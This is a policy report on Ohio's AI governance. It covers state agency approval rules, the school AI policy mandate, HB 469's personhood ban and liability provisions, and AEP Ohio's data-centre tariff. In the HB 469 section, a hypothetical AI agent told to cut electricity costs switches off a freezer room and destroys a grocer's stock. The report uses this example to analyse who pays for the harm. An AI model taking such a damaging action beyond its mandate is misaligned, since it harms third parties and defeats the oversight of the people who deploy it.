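# Ohio's AI policy: the AI personhood bill, school AI rules, the data-centre tariff and the Intel chip plant

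## How Ohio's state agencies and schools must adopt AI rules

Ohio's government acted on artificial intelligence (AI) in several ways between 2022 and 2026. Governor Mike DeWine's administration wrote rules for AI in state agencies, and the legislature ordered every public school district to adopt an AI policy. A pending bill, HB 469, would declare AI systems nonsentient and bar them from legal personhood. The Public Utilities Commission of Ohio (PUCO), which regulates electric utilities, made large data centres pay for most of the grid capacity they reserve. DeWine also backed subsidies for an Intel chip plant that is now at least five years late.

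Ohio's legislature, the General Assembly, has two chambers. The 136th General Assembly sits for 2025 and 2026, and bills it has not passed by the end of the term lapse. Governor DeWine, a Republican, stays in office until January 2027. His lieutenant governor, Jon Husted, ran InnovateOhio, the administration's technology office, until DeWine appointed him to the US Senate in January 2025. Husted lost that seat to the Democrat Sherrod Brown in November 2026, as Stevenson reported in *Sherrod Brown Beats Jon Husted, boosting Democrats' Senate chances* (2026). In the same election Amy Acton, a physician, became the first Democrat in 20 years to win the governorship, according to Salem News' *Democrat Amy Acton defeats Vivek Ramaswamy in Ohio governor's race* (2026).

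Acton's new administration can rewrite the agency rules on its own authority, but only the General Assembly can change the school mandate.

### How a state agency gets approval for an AI tool

The agency rules are in the Ohio Department of Administrative Services' *Use of Artificial Intelligence in State of Ohio Solutions*, a policy numbered IT-17 that took effect on 4 December 2023. The department (DAS) provides shared services such as computing to the rest of state government. IT-17 covers every agency, board and commission under the governor's authority, but not the General Assembly, the courts, local governments or separately elected officials such as the attorney general.

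An agency's obligations depend on whether its tool is generative AI, which produces new text, images, code or audio in response to a prompt, or conventional AI, which does a narrower job such as detecting fraud. In an FAQ also titled *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in State of Ohio Solutions*, DAS explains that conventional tools must meet every requirement of IT-17 except approval by the AI Council. The Council is a multi-agency body with members from the governor's office and from legal, security, privacy, personnel and technology teams.

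For a generative tool, the route runs like this:

1. Staff write up a "use case", a description of the particular job they want the AI to do.
2. The agency's executives review and approve it. Separately, the agency's director or a designee must authorise any use of generative AI for work.
3. The agency's chief legal counsel emails the use case to the AI Council, with an entry for the state's central register of AI uses. The agency cannot start building until the Council approves.
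4. A technical subcommittee examines the riskier cases before they go live. An agency has to appear before it if, for example, the public will use the tool or the tool's output will affect important decisions. The agency must demonstrate the tool and hand over any relevant test results.
5. The agency runs a pilot, tests the data and the output for errors and bias, and documents the tests.
6. Once the tool is running, staff keep checking its output, and the agency sends in a status report every quarter.

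The subcommittee and the quarterly reports are later additions, described in *Ohio's Blueprint for Empowering Statewide AI Innovation* (2025), DAS's entry for a national award for state technology offices. According to the same document, the Council has also approved 19 generative tools in advance, for jobs such as coding, graphic design and summarising documents, and agencies can adopt these without submitting a use case.

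Under IT-17, an employee with permission to use a generative tool may enter only data that counts as a public record. A caseworker could therefore ask for a summary of a published regulation, but not of a client's file. Staff must not enter medical details, Social Security numbers or other sensitive data into publicly accessible models.

A later clause, in IT-17's section on staff training, makes an exception by letting an agency's director, chief legal counsel or chief information officer approve non-public material for a particular use case. Agencies presumably depend on this exception, because their current uses of AI include helping youth parole officers with paperwork and detecting fraudulent unemployment claims, and public records alone would hardly be enough for either job.

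The other main safeguard is human review. Someone has to check AI output for accuracy, appropriateness, privacy and security before anyone acts on it or passes it on. Where an AI decision has legal, financial, personnel, legislative, organisational or regulatory effect, the agency must also have a process for a person to verify the decision. For example, if software marks an unemployment claim as fraudulent, an official has to verify the decision to refuse it, because refusal has legal and financial effect. IT-17 sets no standard for the verification, so an official who clicked "confirm" on a hundred flagged claims in an afternoon could argue that the agency had complied. The policy also contains no penalty. The Council is supposed to audit AI systems against IT-17, and the state's internal auditors offer agencies an advisory review.

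In September 2025, the Ohio Department of Administrative Services reported 101 generative AI uses approved through this process as of that May. The largest groups were coding assistants (16) and tools that evaluate or summarise content (15). Agencies said that 33 uses were in operation, one was ready to launch, six were in development and 15 were at the proof-of-concept stage. The other 46 had no reported status.

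DAS wrote that about a third of the approved uses were "already yielding results", but this only means that agencies had started using them. DAS still listed a common way to measure their value as future work. The totals are a year and a half old, and they probably understate how much generative AI agencies use, since a tool from the pre-approved list needs no use case.

### From a voluntary toolkit to a legal duty

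The school rule began in Husted's office too. He held forums on AI around the state in 2023, which, according to DAS, showed that teachers, parents and policymakers needed guidance. In February 2024 InnovateOhio and the AI Education Project (aiEDU), a nonprofit, launched an AI Toolkit to help school districts write policies. Husted then convened a coalition of educators, businesses, nonprofits and state officials. In November 2024 the coalition published a strategy recommending that every district set up an AI workgroup, adopt a policy and train its staff, according to the Ohio Department of Education and Workforce's *AI in Education* (2025).

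Districts could ignore all of this. Christopher Lockhart, the technology chief of Columbus City Schools, the state's largest district, told Tech & Learning that the state had provided good resources but that there had "never really been that push" to make schools decide. In the summer of 2025, after Husted had left for Washington, the General Assembly added a mandate to HB 96, the state operating budget for July 2025 to June 2027. Andrew Brenner, the Republican who chairs the state Senate's education committee, explained to the Dayton Daily News that students and teachers were already using AI and that it was time for schools to decide how.

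### What the law requires of schools

The mandate is now Section 3301.24, *Artificial intelligence policy*, of the Ohio Revised Code (2025). The first of its two paragraphs gave the education department until 31 December 2025 to write a model policy on the appropriate use of AI by students and staff for educational purposes. The department announced the model on 30 December (Ohio Department of Education and Workforce, 2025).

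The second paragraph gave schools until 1 July 2026 to adopt their own policy. It applies to three kinds of public school: ordinary school districts, community schools (Ohio's name for charter schools, which are publicly funded but independently run) and STEM schools, which specialise in science and technology. It does not cover private schools. Any district or school "may adopt" the department's model, and the department has confirmed that they can use it exactly as written (*Department releases model policy for artificial intelligence in education*, 2026).

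In practice, the duty falls on the school board, which must vote in open session. By custom, not law, most Ohio boards read a policy at one meeting and vote on it at a later one, according to the law firm KJK's *Ohio's July 1, 2026 School AI Policy Deadline* (2026). Changing the policy later requires another board vote.

Section 3301.24 does not specify what a local policy must contain. As worded, it would allow a board to comply by adopting a single sentence banning AI from its classrooms. The section does not require schools to teach about AI, use it, or submit their policies to anyone. It also sets no penalty for missing the deadline and provides no funding for meeting it.

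Some press reports describe a stricter law. Quackenbush, in *Ohio first state to require AI guidelines in all public schools*, citing the trade publication EdWeek Market Brief, wrote that a district with its own policy must align it with the state's guidelines. The statute contains no such condition. Its only content requirement, on appropriate use by students and staff, applies to the department's model policy and not to the policies districts adopt. KJK reads the law the same way. The Dayton Daily News also reported that the legislature had told the department to collect data on how schools use AI. Section 3301.24 does not include that duty either, so if it exists it must be elsewhere in the budget.

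Ohio was one of the first states to require AI policies in public schools, as Axios reported in *Ohio schools must set AI policies by mid-2026* (2025), but it wasn't the first. Tennessee passed a law in 2024, more than a year before HB 96, that required local school boards and charter schools to adopt policies on AI use by students and staff. WHIO's *Ohio becomes first state to require AI policies in public schools* (2026) and KJK both make the common mistake of calling Ohio the first.

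### The model policy and what one district did with it

Since the statute prescribes so little, the real content of Ohio's school rules comes from the Ohio Department of Education and Workforce's model. It has ten parts, and much of it is general commitment: the district will build "AI literacy", keep people at the centre of decisions and protect student data. The working rules are fewer:

- Teachers spell out, in the syllabus or the assignment, when students may use AI and how to cite it.
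- Nobody may use a tool that the district has not approved, and no assignment may require a tool that the district cannot provide.
- Students may use AI for support such as brainstorming or feedback, but AI-generated work must not replace their own.
- The district vets each tool for privacy, security, accessibility and cost before adopting it.
- A standing workgroup of teachers, board members, students and outsiders such as local employers advises on the policy and helps to keep it current.

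The department left some of the hardest parts to the districts. For example, its model policy recommends only that the district "should specify procedures" for investigating suspected cheating.

The school board in Niles, a small city in north-east Ohio, adopted an AI policy in November 2024, well before the mandate, and revised it on 24 March 2026. The revised *ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE ("AI")* (2024) reproduces most of the state model almost word for word, including the definitions and the sections on AI literacy, privacy, acceptable use and academic integrity. It also includes the state's closing note to administrators, which suggests that districts "may want to consider" a separate model policy on sexual images made or shared without consent. That note is advice for districts and doesn't belong in a policy that sets rules for students and staff.

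The differences are more useful, because they fill some of the gaps:

| Subject | State model | Niles policy |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Names no official to oversee compliance | Technology supervisor oversees compliance |
| Approved tools | District vets each tool | Only "closed" AI tools that a committee has reviewed |
| Staff and confidential data | General duty to follow privacy rules | No confidential data in tools without safeguards; otherwise a supervisor's approval first |
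| Fake images and statements | Bans bullying and harassment with AI | Also bans false depictions of students, staff, volunteers or board members that a reasonable person would find objectionable |
| Students with disabilities | Suggests a review of related policies | Refers specific uses to the student's individual education plan |
| Discipline | Points to existing policies | Up to expulsion for students and dismissal for staff |

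The Niles rule on closed tools confuses the privacy of a model with the privacy of student data. Niles defines closed AI as systems whose developers keep the code and the model private, and treats these as safer and more reliable than open ones. But ordinary consumer chatbots are closed in this sense, and KJK says their standard terms are too weak on confidentiality for student records. A district could also run an open model on its own computers without sending any data outside. The contract and the committee's review are what protect students, and Niles does require the review.

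Niles probably took these additions from a template. Another district's *ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE ("AI")* (2025), which its board revised a month later, has the same policy number and opening paragraphs. Both policies come from Neola, a company that sells policy templates to school boards. Columbus seems to have used the same source. Lockhart said his district based its section on fake images on the state's model, but the wording quoted in WOSU's *Columbus City Schools to consider new AI policy giving teachers discretion* (2026) matches the clause in the Niles policy and appears nowhere in the model. So a private template has shaped Ohio's school rules alongside the state's model, and it is stricter than that model on discipline and confidential data.

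Neither text deals adequately with special education, which KJK considers the widest gap. In 2025 the federal appeals court that covers Ohio upheld a ruling that a Tennessee school system had failed a dyslexic student who graduated with a 3.4 grade average. He had dictated a topic, pasted it into an AI program that wrote the paper, and run the result through the writing tool Grammarly. The court found that this and his other accommodations had hidden his inability to read when the school should have been teaching him. An Ohio district could adopt the state model unchanged, meet the July deadline and still lose a similar case. KJK sells policy reviews to schools and so has an interest in pointing out gaps, but the text supports it here. The model's only provisions on special education are a seat on the workgroup and a suggestion to review related policies. Niles's policy at least refers the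 question to the education plan, and so to the people who should answer it.

The model policy also doesn't cover AI detectors, which are programs that estimate whether a machine wrote a text. KJK cites a Stanford-led study in which detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of English-test essays by non-native writers. A district that disciplines students based on a detector score would be taking a serious risk.

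### What has happened since the deadline

The state does not appear to have published a count of the districts that met the July 2026 deadline, which is unsurprising because Section 3301.24 does not require schools to report. The large districts whose votes made the news met the deadline, some narrowly. Columbus adopted its policy on 31 March 2026, after nearly a year of work. Signal Akron reported that Akron's board voted on 22 June, using the Neola template. Cleveland's board voted the next day, and Signal Cleveland found that entire sections of its policy matched the state model. These cases show little about smaller districts and charter schools, where a missed deadline would attract less attention.

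There is even less evidence of effects in classrooms. No study of the Ohio mandate seems to exist, and the policies have been in force for less than one full school year. Research from elsewhere would not fill the gap, since Gaines (2026) described the research on how AI can help students as extremely limited in *Schools are experimenting with AI with little evidence or policy*.

The available evidence comes from interviews, mostly in Cleveland, where the district blocks unapproved AI tools on its wireless network. Chris Serio, a high-school English teacher there, told Signal Cleveland that the number of students using AI to do their assignments had exploded over the previous two years. He wanted students to pass a competency test before using AI, and thought the new policy ignored how little many of them knew about judging sources and technology. He also said that an AI feedback tool in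 the district's English curriculum regularly flags writing as plagiarised when he knows it is not, because he helped the student write it. Vetting a tool for privacy and cost will not necessarily reveal this fault.

Victor Lee, a Stanford researcher who studies AI in schools, welcomed Ohio's push for districts to act, since surveys suggest that only about a quarter of US districts have an AI policy. But he complained that "AI literacy" remained vague, and said teachers would need training before any policy changed what students learn. Amara Owens, a Cleveland student about to enter tenth grade, wanted to know whether the district would bring AI into lessons or just allow teachers to use it if they wished. The state model would permit either, since it commits a district to putting AI into "relevant curriculum" but lets teachers decide on each assignment.

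## What House Bill 469 would change when an AI system causes harm

The agency policy and the school mandate are already in force, but HB 469 is only a proposal and will lapse at the end of the legislative term unless the General Assembly passes it within weeks. Seven of its twelve sections cover who has to pay when an AI system causes harm. The bill would also ban marriage to chatbots, a provision that late-night television made fun of.

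The bill's only sponsor is Thaddeus Claggett, a Republican from Licking County, just east of Columbus. He also chairs the House committee that has had the bill since October 2025.

### What the bill contains

The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would add a chapter to the Ohio Revised Code, the state's collected statutes. The bill defines AI as any software, machine or system that can simulate "humanlike cognitive functions", such as learning or problem solving, and that produces output using data-driven algorithms, rules-based logic "or other computational methods".

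The bill's definition of AI covers far more than chatbots. Cory Scott, who heads a cybersecurity and privacy centre at Cleveland State University, told the committee that it would include spellcheckers and GPS navigation (Evans, 2025, *What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood*). TechNet, a trade group whose members include several leading AI firms, also called the definition too broad. The wording supports them, since finding the fastest route is a kind of problem solving and the bill has no exception for simple tools.

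The bill then declares AI systems "nonsentient", meaning incapable of feeling anything, "for all purposes under the laws of this state". It also denies them legal personhood, which allows people and corporations to hold rights, own property and bear liability. An AI system could not own property, marry, or serve as an officer, director or manager of a company, and any attempted marriage or appointment would be void.

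The rules on harm come next:

- The "owner or user who directed or employed the AI" is responsible for any harm it causes, direct or indirect, even through misuse.
- Developers and manufacturers may be liable as well, if a defect in the design, construction or instructions caused the harm.
- Owners must keep "proper oversight and control measures" over any system that could affect people's welfare, property or public safety. Failing to guard against a foreseeable risk may count as negligence.
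- The AI system itself cannot be liable for anything.
- Developers, manufacturers and owners must give priority to safety mechanisms.
- Calling a system "aligned" (roughly, built to act as its makers intend), "ethically trained" or "value locked" does not on its own reduce anyone's liability.
- A person seeking damages from a parent company must show that someone deliberately underfunded an AI subsidiary to avoid paying, used the corporate structure to hide or deflect liability, or controlled the AI decisions directly while sheltering behind layers of companies.
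- After an incident involving significant bodily harm, death or major property damage, owners or developers must promptly notify "the relevant authorities".

The bill sets no fine for breaking these rules and assigns no agency to enforce them, so in practice people who were harmed would have to enforce them by suing.

### A worked example

Suppose a warehouse company in Toledo buys an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks with little supervision, from a software firm. The firm built the agent on a language model from a large AI lab. A supervisor tells the agent to cut the electricity bill. The agent switches off a freezer room overnight, and $400,000 worth of a grocer's frozen food spoils.

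| Party | Role under HB 469 | What the party would owe |
|---|---|---|
| Warehouse company | Owner, because it deploys and operates the agent | Oversight, safety measures, responsibility for the loss and probably an incident report |
| Supervisor | User, because he directed the agent | Responsibility for the loss |
| Software firm | Developer and manufacturer; perhaps also an owner | Safety measures, and damages if a defect caused the loss |
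| AI lab | Developer of the underlying model; perhaps also an owner | The same as the software firm |
| AI agent | None | Nothing |

The "perhaps" entries come from the bill's definition of an owner, which includes anyone who "creates, controls, deploys, operates, or otherwise exercises authority over" an AI system. The software firm created the agent, so it is an owner and could have the same obligations as the warehouse. That would make the separate, more lenient rule for developers largely pointless. The firm would argue that only an owner "who directed or employed the AI" is responsible for harm, and that it did neither that evening. This is probably the better reading, but those words could also be read as applying only to users.

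The bill's phrase is "owner or user", but Signal Cleveland's *Ohio lawmakers discuss banning AI marriages* described harm as the legal responsibility of developers, and Evans wrote "the user or the developer". These press reports are accurate only if creating a system is enough to make a developer responsible as an owner.

A bigger uncertainty is whether the warehouse has to pay if it did nothing wrong. Suppose it had tested the agent for months and installed a temperature alarm, which failed that night. Section 1357.06(A) makes any harm the owner's or user's responsibility and doesn't mention fault. Taken alone, it looks like strict liability, which means paying for harm however careful you were. But section 1357.07 makes poor supervision a possible ground for negligence, which the grocer would hardly need to prove if the warehouse had to pay anyway.

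One way to reconcile the two sections is to read 1357.06(A) as a rule about whose act it was. A court would treat the supervisor as having switched off the freezer by hand, then decide whether that was careless. This reading gives both sections an effect and fits Claggett's stated aims. But a judge could reasonably choose strict liability instead, and the whole $400,000 might depend on that choice.

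This is harder because the bill has no rule on "emergent properties", which it defines as unanticipated behaviour that arises from a system's complex algorithms. That definition might well describe an agent that saves electricity by thawing the stock. But *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (Strohacker, 2025), written for the Legislative Service Commission, the General Assembly's research staff, points out that the bill never uses the term after defining it. A rule could have settled whether unanticipated behaviour is an excuse.

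The grocer might also sue the software firm over a design defect. Two of the committee's witnesses disagreed about whether current law covers such a claim. TechNet argued that product liability already covers negligent or defective design. Scott said that it generally doesn't cover software, because software is not tangible personal property. Ohio's product liability statute defines a product as tangible property, so Scott seems to be right, at least for software sold on its own. HB 469 would make developers liable "consistent with principles of product liability" without changing that definition, so the grocer could lose this claim even if the design was defective.

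Spoiled food worth $400,000 probably counts as major property damage and so would require an incident report, but the bill sets no threshold for such damage and no deadline for the report. The warehouse manager would also have to guess whether "the relevant authorities" are the police, the attorney general or the agriculture department.

The bill also leaves unclear who would own what the agent produced. Suppose it had also written a useful program for forecasting stock. The bill attributes assets that an AI system generates to "the person responsible for the AI system's development, deployment, or operation". The software firm developed the agent, while the warehouse deployed and operates it, and the bill doesn't rank these roles. It doesn't mention contracts, although the sales contract would normally settle the matter.

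The same clause covers assets that an AI system "managed". Read literally, it would attribute the grocer's frozen food to the warehouse, because the warehouse's agent was managing it. A court would surely avoid this result, but the drafters could prevent it with a few words.

### How much would change

Ohio law already doesn't treat AI as a person. The Revised Code's general definition of a person covers individuals, corporations, trusts, partnerships and associations, and nothing in it suggests that software is included. Today the grocer could not sue the agent and would sue the warehouse instead. Unless their contract promised more, the outcome would depend on whether the warehouse had taken reasonable care of the food.

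The bill's bans on AI systems marrying, holding company office or owning property would therefore mostly confirm existing law. Its rules on harm could change the law more. The largest change would be strict liability, if courts read the bill as imposing it. Less obviously, the section on labels such as "aligned" makes owners "responsible for demonstrating adequate safety features". That might require the warehouse to prove that its safeguards were good enough, whereas in an ordinary negligence case the person suing has to prove carelessness.

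The effect on parent companies is harder to predict. Ohio courts already allow claims against a parent that completely controlled a subsidiary and used that control for fraud or a similarly unlawful act. HB 469's conditions look easier to meet, especially the underfunding condition, but it is unclear from the bill whether they would replace the courts' test or add to it.

Meeker (2025), in *H.B. 469 Fiscal Note & Local Impact Statement*, found no direct cost to the state or local governments, which makes sense because no agency would have new duties. Meeker also suggested that clearer liability rules might make AI cases easier for courts to decide, but that is doubtful for this draft of the bill. TechNet predicted more uncertainty and litigation, and the freezer example supports that prediction.

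### The case for the bill

Claggett's main concern is that people will avoid responsibility by blaming machines. "Humans are responsible, humans are liable before the court," he said at the first hearing, in October 2025. He told Evans that courts were not ready for systems that imitate human activity, and that the law needed a clear line before AI became part of daily life. He also argued on religious grounds that humans are made in the image of God and no machine can be, however well it imitates us, just as a donkey that could speak would still not be human.

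According to Fox News, he wanted the marriage ban to stop AI from acquiring a spouse's legal powers, such as making medical or financial decisions for someone else. The bill doesn't mention powers of attorney, though its general ban on AI personhood would presumably cover them.

Brendan Steinhauser, head of the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, testified that the bill would close a "dangerous loophole" in which a company deploys an AI agent and then blames it for the damage. The loophole is narrower than that, because an Ohio company can't pass its liability to an agent that has no legal existence. But it can argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent did, and so nobody was negligent. That defence will probably become more common as AI agents take on longer tasks with less supervision. The personhood ban doesn't address it. Only the liability rules could, and they are the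 least clear part of the bill.

### The burden on users and developers

The Consumer Choice Center, an advocacy group that favours light regulation, argues in *Married to the Wrong Idea* that the liability rules would fall hardest on small businesses and creators without legal teams. It also warns that firms might collect more data about their users to prove that they were overseeing their systems. TechNet called the liability rules "an existential risk" for developers. Both concerns have some basis, since the bill's definition of an owner can cover anyone from an AI lab to a corner shop.

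Claggett has tried to reassure developers by saying that if a company's software is correct, the law won't blame the company when somebody misuses it. The bill contains such a protection, but it might not cover a developer that also counts as an owner.

Other warnings go further than the wording supports. The Consumer Choice Center fears that Ohio would void smart contracts, which are programs that move digital assets automatically when certain conditions are met. Under the property section, an AI system can't be a legal entity that owns or controls property, but the section doesn't void transactions that software carries out for someone else. The bill uses the word "void" for marriages, company appointments and attempts to hold an AI system liable, but not in the property section.

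Scott proposed amending the bill rather than rejecting it. He wanted to narrow its definition of AI and explicitly extend product liability to software, with an exemption for open-source developers, who could not bear the cost. He would also replace the vague duty to "prioritize safety" with a requirement that companies disclose how they assessed risks during development. These changes would fix many of the problems in the freezer example, but not the uncertainty about fault.

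### Can a legislature declare that AI feels nothing?

The most basic objection is to the bill's declaration that AI systems are nonsentient. *Ohio's AI personhood ban risks outlawing the future* (Alexander and Simon, 2025), by a human rights lawyer and a philosophy professor, agrees that people should not be able to marry ChatGPT and considers it unlikely that today's systems are sentient. But it argues that whether something has feelings is a question of fact, and so not one for the law to decide. The law bars people from marrying animals without declaring that animals feel nothing. The paper adds that under HB 469, no test could establish that an AI system was conscious, whatever scientists learned later.

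Supporters can reasonably reply that a legal status need not be a claim of fact. A corporation is a person in law, and nobody concludes that it has a mind. The declaration applies only to "purposes under the laws of this state", so it could be an instruction to judges to treat AI as nonsentient, whether or not it is in fact sentient.

This reply works well for the ban on personhood. It works less well for the declaration of nonsentience, partly because Claggett presents that as a claim of fact. He told Evans that the bill was trying to define "what will forever and always be non-sentient". The declaration is also unnecessary, because every rule on marriage, property and harm would work the same without it. The General Assembly can deny AI systems legal personhood without ruling on whether they have feelings, since corporations are legal persons without having feelings and animals that have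 feelings are not legal persons.

The declaration could stop Ohio's courts and agencies from acting on new evidence. If the state later passed a law protecting all sentient beings from cruelty, for example, a judge might have to exclude AI systems without hearing any evidence about them. A later General Assembly could repeal the declaration by an ordinary vote, though. Alexander and Simon suggest requiring periodic review, which would cost little and would at least bring the question back to legislators.

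Scott would replace "sentience" with "consciousness", because animals are sentient but nobody trusts them with important decisions. This might bring the bill closer to what matters for legal responsibility, but whether a machine is conscious is as much a question of fact as whether it is sentient.

Alexander and Simon are less convincing when they ask whether a patient with an AI-driven brain implant could still marry. The bill counts every natural person as a person, including a patient with an implant. But the implant would count as AI, so the patient, as its user, might be responsible for any harm it caused.

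### What other states have done

Idaho and Utah have barred AI from personhood with much simpler laws. Idaho's HB 720, from 2022, reserves legal rights and personhood for human beings, according to Fox News. Utah's HB 249 bars courts and government bodies from recognising the personhood of nonhuman entities, including AI, land, plants and bodies of water. As Fox News describes them, neither law addresses whether AI is sentient or sets rules on who pays for harm.

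Missouri legislators have introduced a bill closer to Ohio's that would declare AI nonsentient and bar it from marrying, serving as a company officer or owning property. In Kentucky, Democratic representative Adrielle Camuel proposed a bill in September 2026 to confirm that AI is not a person and that nobody can use it to avoid criminal liability (James, 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*). Her bill addresses Claggett's main worry without declaring whether AI is sentient.

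### Why the bill has stalled

Claggett introduced HB 469 on 23 September 2025, and the House referred it to his Technology and Innovation Committee on 1 October. The Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469* page lists three hearings. Claggett testified on 21 October, and Steinhauser and John Crisp of the company Falcon Forge AI spoke in favour on 4 November. On 13 November the committee heard TechNet's David Edmonson, the only registered opponent, along with Scott and Stephanie Stock of Ohio Advocates for Medical Freedom, who registered as "interested parties".

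After the last hearing, Claggett promised amendments, including a tighter definition of AI. As of August 2026, the Ohio House of Representatives' *Technology and Innovation* committee page for the bill listed no amendment and no fourth hearing. There is no sign of a committee vote since then.

Other AI bills have made little more progress. In November 2025 Claggett told State Affairs that his committee was reviewing about 15 AI measures and that he expected many of them to get out of committee (*Ohio legislators slam latest federal threat to curtail state AI laws*, 2025). A year later eight were still there, according to Ford's *Ohio AI regulations likely to stall as lawmakers approach December deadline* (2026), which cites the Ohio Capital Journal. Ford wrote that major AI regulation was unlikely to pass before the end of the year.

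Some of the stalled proposals would create enforcement powers that HB 469 lacks. HB 524 would let the state investigate developers whose models generate content encouraging self-harm or violence, and impose civil penalties of up to $50,000 per violation. Senate Bill 163 would require watermarks on AI-generated material and make AI-generated child sexual abuse material a felony. HB 185 would give people ownership of their own image, with civil penalties for malicious deepfakes. The committee held a fifth hearing on HB 185 and a first on Senate Bill 163 in June 2026. It has also considered HB 392, the Ohio Right to Compute Act, which would limit further regulation of computing.

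WCPO's *Why Ohio doesn't have any artificial intelligence regulations*, from May 2026, reports legislative leaders' reasons for the delays. House Speaker Matt Huffman said members found it hard to work out what they could do, and he doubted that a state could regulate an industry that crosses state lines. President Donald Trump had also signed an executive order that threatens some federal funding for states whose AI rules are too "onerous". The order is probably a greater threat to HB 469's liability rules than to its ban on AI personhood, which would cost companies almost nothing.

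None of this fully explains why HB 469 has gone a year without a hearing even though its sponsor runs the committee. To become law in the few weeks left this term, the bill would need a committee vote, passage by both chambers and the governor's approval. Otherwise a member will have to reintroduce it in 2027.

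## How AEP Ohio's data-centre tariff charges for reserved power

In July 2025, after a 14-month case, PUCO's five commissioners, whom the governor appoints, adopted Ohio's rules on the power that data centres reserve. Unlike HB 469, the rules did not need the General Assembly's approval. They apply to customers of AEP Ohio, a unit of American Electric Power (AEP) that serves 1.5 million customers, including most of the data centres in central Ohio.

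Data centres are buildings full of computer servers, which run AI systems, websites and other online services. The largest can use as much electricity as 100,000 homes, according to Ohio Consumers' Counsel's *Quick Facts*. (The Consumers' Counsel is the state agency that represents residential customers.)

Before a large site opens, the utility has to build enough lines and substations for the most power the site might draw. The developer reserves that amount, called its contract capacity, in megawatts (MW). If a developer reserves 100 MW but never draws more than 40, someone still has to pay for the lines and substations built for the other 60. In the past, all customers shared such costs. PUCO responded with a special tariff, which is a set of prices and conditions for one class of customer.

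### From a moratorium to a 5-0 vote

In March 2023 AEP Ohio stopped signing agreements with new data centres in central Ohio. The area generates little of its own power, and the utility said the lines bringing electricity in had reached their limit. The moratorium lasted 28 months. *Undermining Ohio's Competitive Edge* (2026), from the Buckeye Institute, a free-market think tank, objects that AEP Ohio imposed it without asking PUCO first.

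AEP Ohio applied for the tariff on 14 May 2024, in case 24-508-EL-ATA. One of its executives testified that demand from data centres in central Ohio had grown from about 100 MW in 2020 to 600 MW in 2024, and that signed agreements would raise it to 5,000 MW by 2030. More than 50 customers had asked about another 30,000 MW, according to Power Magazine's *Regulator Approves AEP Ohio's Landmark Data Center Tariff*.

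The parties then split into two camps, and each proposed a settlement to PUCO. Microsoft, Amazon, Google and an affiliate of Meta filed theirs on 10 October 2024, along with several electricity suppliers and the energy group of the Ohio Manufacturers' Association. They wanted a lower minimum payment, shorter and more flexible contracts, and rules that covered all heavy users of electricity, not just one industry. They also asked PUCO to investigate faster ways to relieve the lines, such as batteries.

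AEP Ohio, PUCO's staff, the Consumers' Counsel, Walmart and others jointly filed the stricter settlement on 23 October. Power Magazine lists the manufacturers' group among the settlement's backers, but PUCO (2025) puts the group on the opposing side.

On 9 July 2025 the commissioners voted 5–0 to adopt AEP Ohio's settlement with a small change to the collateral rules (PUCO, *Minutes of the Commission Meeting*, 2025). The tariff took effect on 23 July, and AEP Ohio had to lift its moratorium.

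### What a developer has to do

The current terms are in the utility's tariff book (AEP Ohio, 2026), and AEP Ohio's *Data Center Tariff* page explains how to apply. A developer goes through these steps:

1. **Check the threshold.** The tariff covers data centres above 25 MW, including cryptocurrency mines. AEP Ohio adds up the new sites of affiliated companies, so splitting a project doesn't avoid it. Sites with agreements from before 23 July 2025 keep easier terms unless they expand by more than 25 MW.
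2. **Pay for a study.** The developer must control a specific piece of land and pay between $10,000 and $100,000, depending on the size of the project. AEP Ohio then works out which new lines the site needs.
3. **Sign two contracts within 60 days.** One makes the developer repay all construction costs if it cancels, or delays by more than a year, before the site is connected. The other fixes the contract capacity. A developer that misses the deadline loses its place in the queue.
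4. **Prove its finances.** A developer without strong credit ratings and a large cash reserve must provide a guarantee, a bank's letter of credit or cash. The amount is half of all the minimum charges over the contract.
5. **Build up demand over at most four years.** The capacity it pays towards starts at 50% or more of the final figure and rises to at least 90% in the fourth year.
6. **Pay the minimum demand charge for eight more years.** With a four-year ramp, the contract therefore lasts 12 years.

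A developer that never switches its site on still owes the charges for the whole initial term, unless AEP Ohio agrees otherwise. Amazon or Google could probably meet the financial test without posting collateral, so the collateral rule mostly affects smaller developers.

A customer can also pay an exit fee to end the contract early, but only after the fifth year following the ramp, when three years of the contract remain. The fee is three years of minimum charges, the same amount the customer would owe if it kept the contract and left the building empty. A more useful option is to ask AEP Ohio to reassign up to 25% of the reserved capacity to another data centre, although the customer can't profit from the transfer.

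### What the minimum charge costs

The tariff charges a data centre for 85% of its reserved power, which is the most the site may draw at any one moment. The customer separately buys energy, which is what the site uses over time, measured in megawatt-hours. Many reports, including AEP Ohio's own press release (AEP Ohio, 2025), mistakenly describe the tariff as a charge for 85% of the energy a data centre signs up for.

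The minimum charge covers at most 85% of a site's contract capacity, and a smaller share for smaller sites. A site that reserves between 25 and 75 MW pays for at least 15 MW, plus 85% of whatever it reserves above 25 MW. Above 75 MW, the minimum rises by one megawatt for each additional megawatt reserved, until it reaches 85% of contract capacity.

| Reserved capacity | Minimum AEP Ohio bills after the ramp | Share of reserved capacity |
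|---|---|---|
| 30 MW | 19.25 MW | 64% |
| 50 MW | 36.25 MW | 72.5% |
| 75 MW | 57.5 MW | 77% |
| 100 MW | 82.5 MW | 82.5% |
| 200 MW | 170 MW | 85% |

Suppose a company reserves 100 MW for its only new site in AEP Ohio's territory, and the site peaks at 40 MW. AEP Ohio bills it for 82.5 MW, although most summaries of the tariff would suggest 85 MW. The minimum for a single site reaches the full 85% of reserved power only when the company reserves about 117 MW. If the company opened a second site of the same size, AEP Ohio would count both as 200 MW, and the combined minimum would be 170 MW.

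The law firm Vorys gives the minimum under the earlier terms as 65%, in *Public Utilities Commission of Ohio Authorizes Tariff for AEP Ohio's Data Center* (2025). AEP Ohio's tariff book has 60%, both for existing data centres and for other large customers. At the current distribution charge of $8.08 per kilowatt a month, for customers on what the utility calls primary voltage, the half-used site would pay:

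| Basis of the bill | Billed demand | Monthly charge |
|---|---|---|
| Actual peak, with no minimum | 40 MW | $323,200 |
| Existing data centre, 60% minimum | 60 MW | $484,800 |
| New data centre | 82.5 MW | $666,600 |

The new terms cost this site about $2.2 million a year more than the old ones. Over a 12-year contract, the minimum distribution charges total about $87 million, so a developer without good credit would have to post at least $44 million in collateral.

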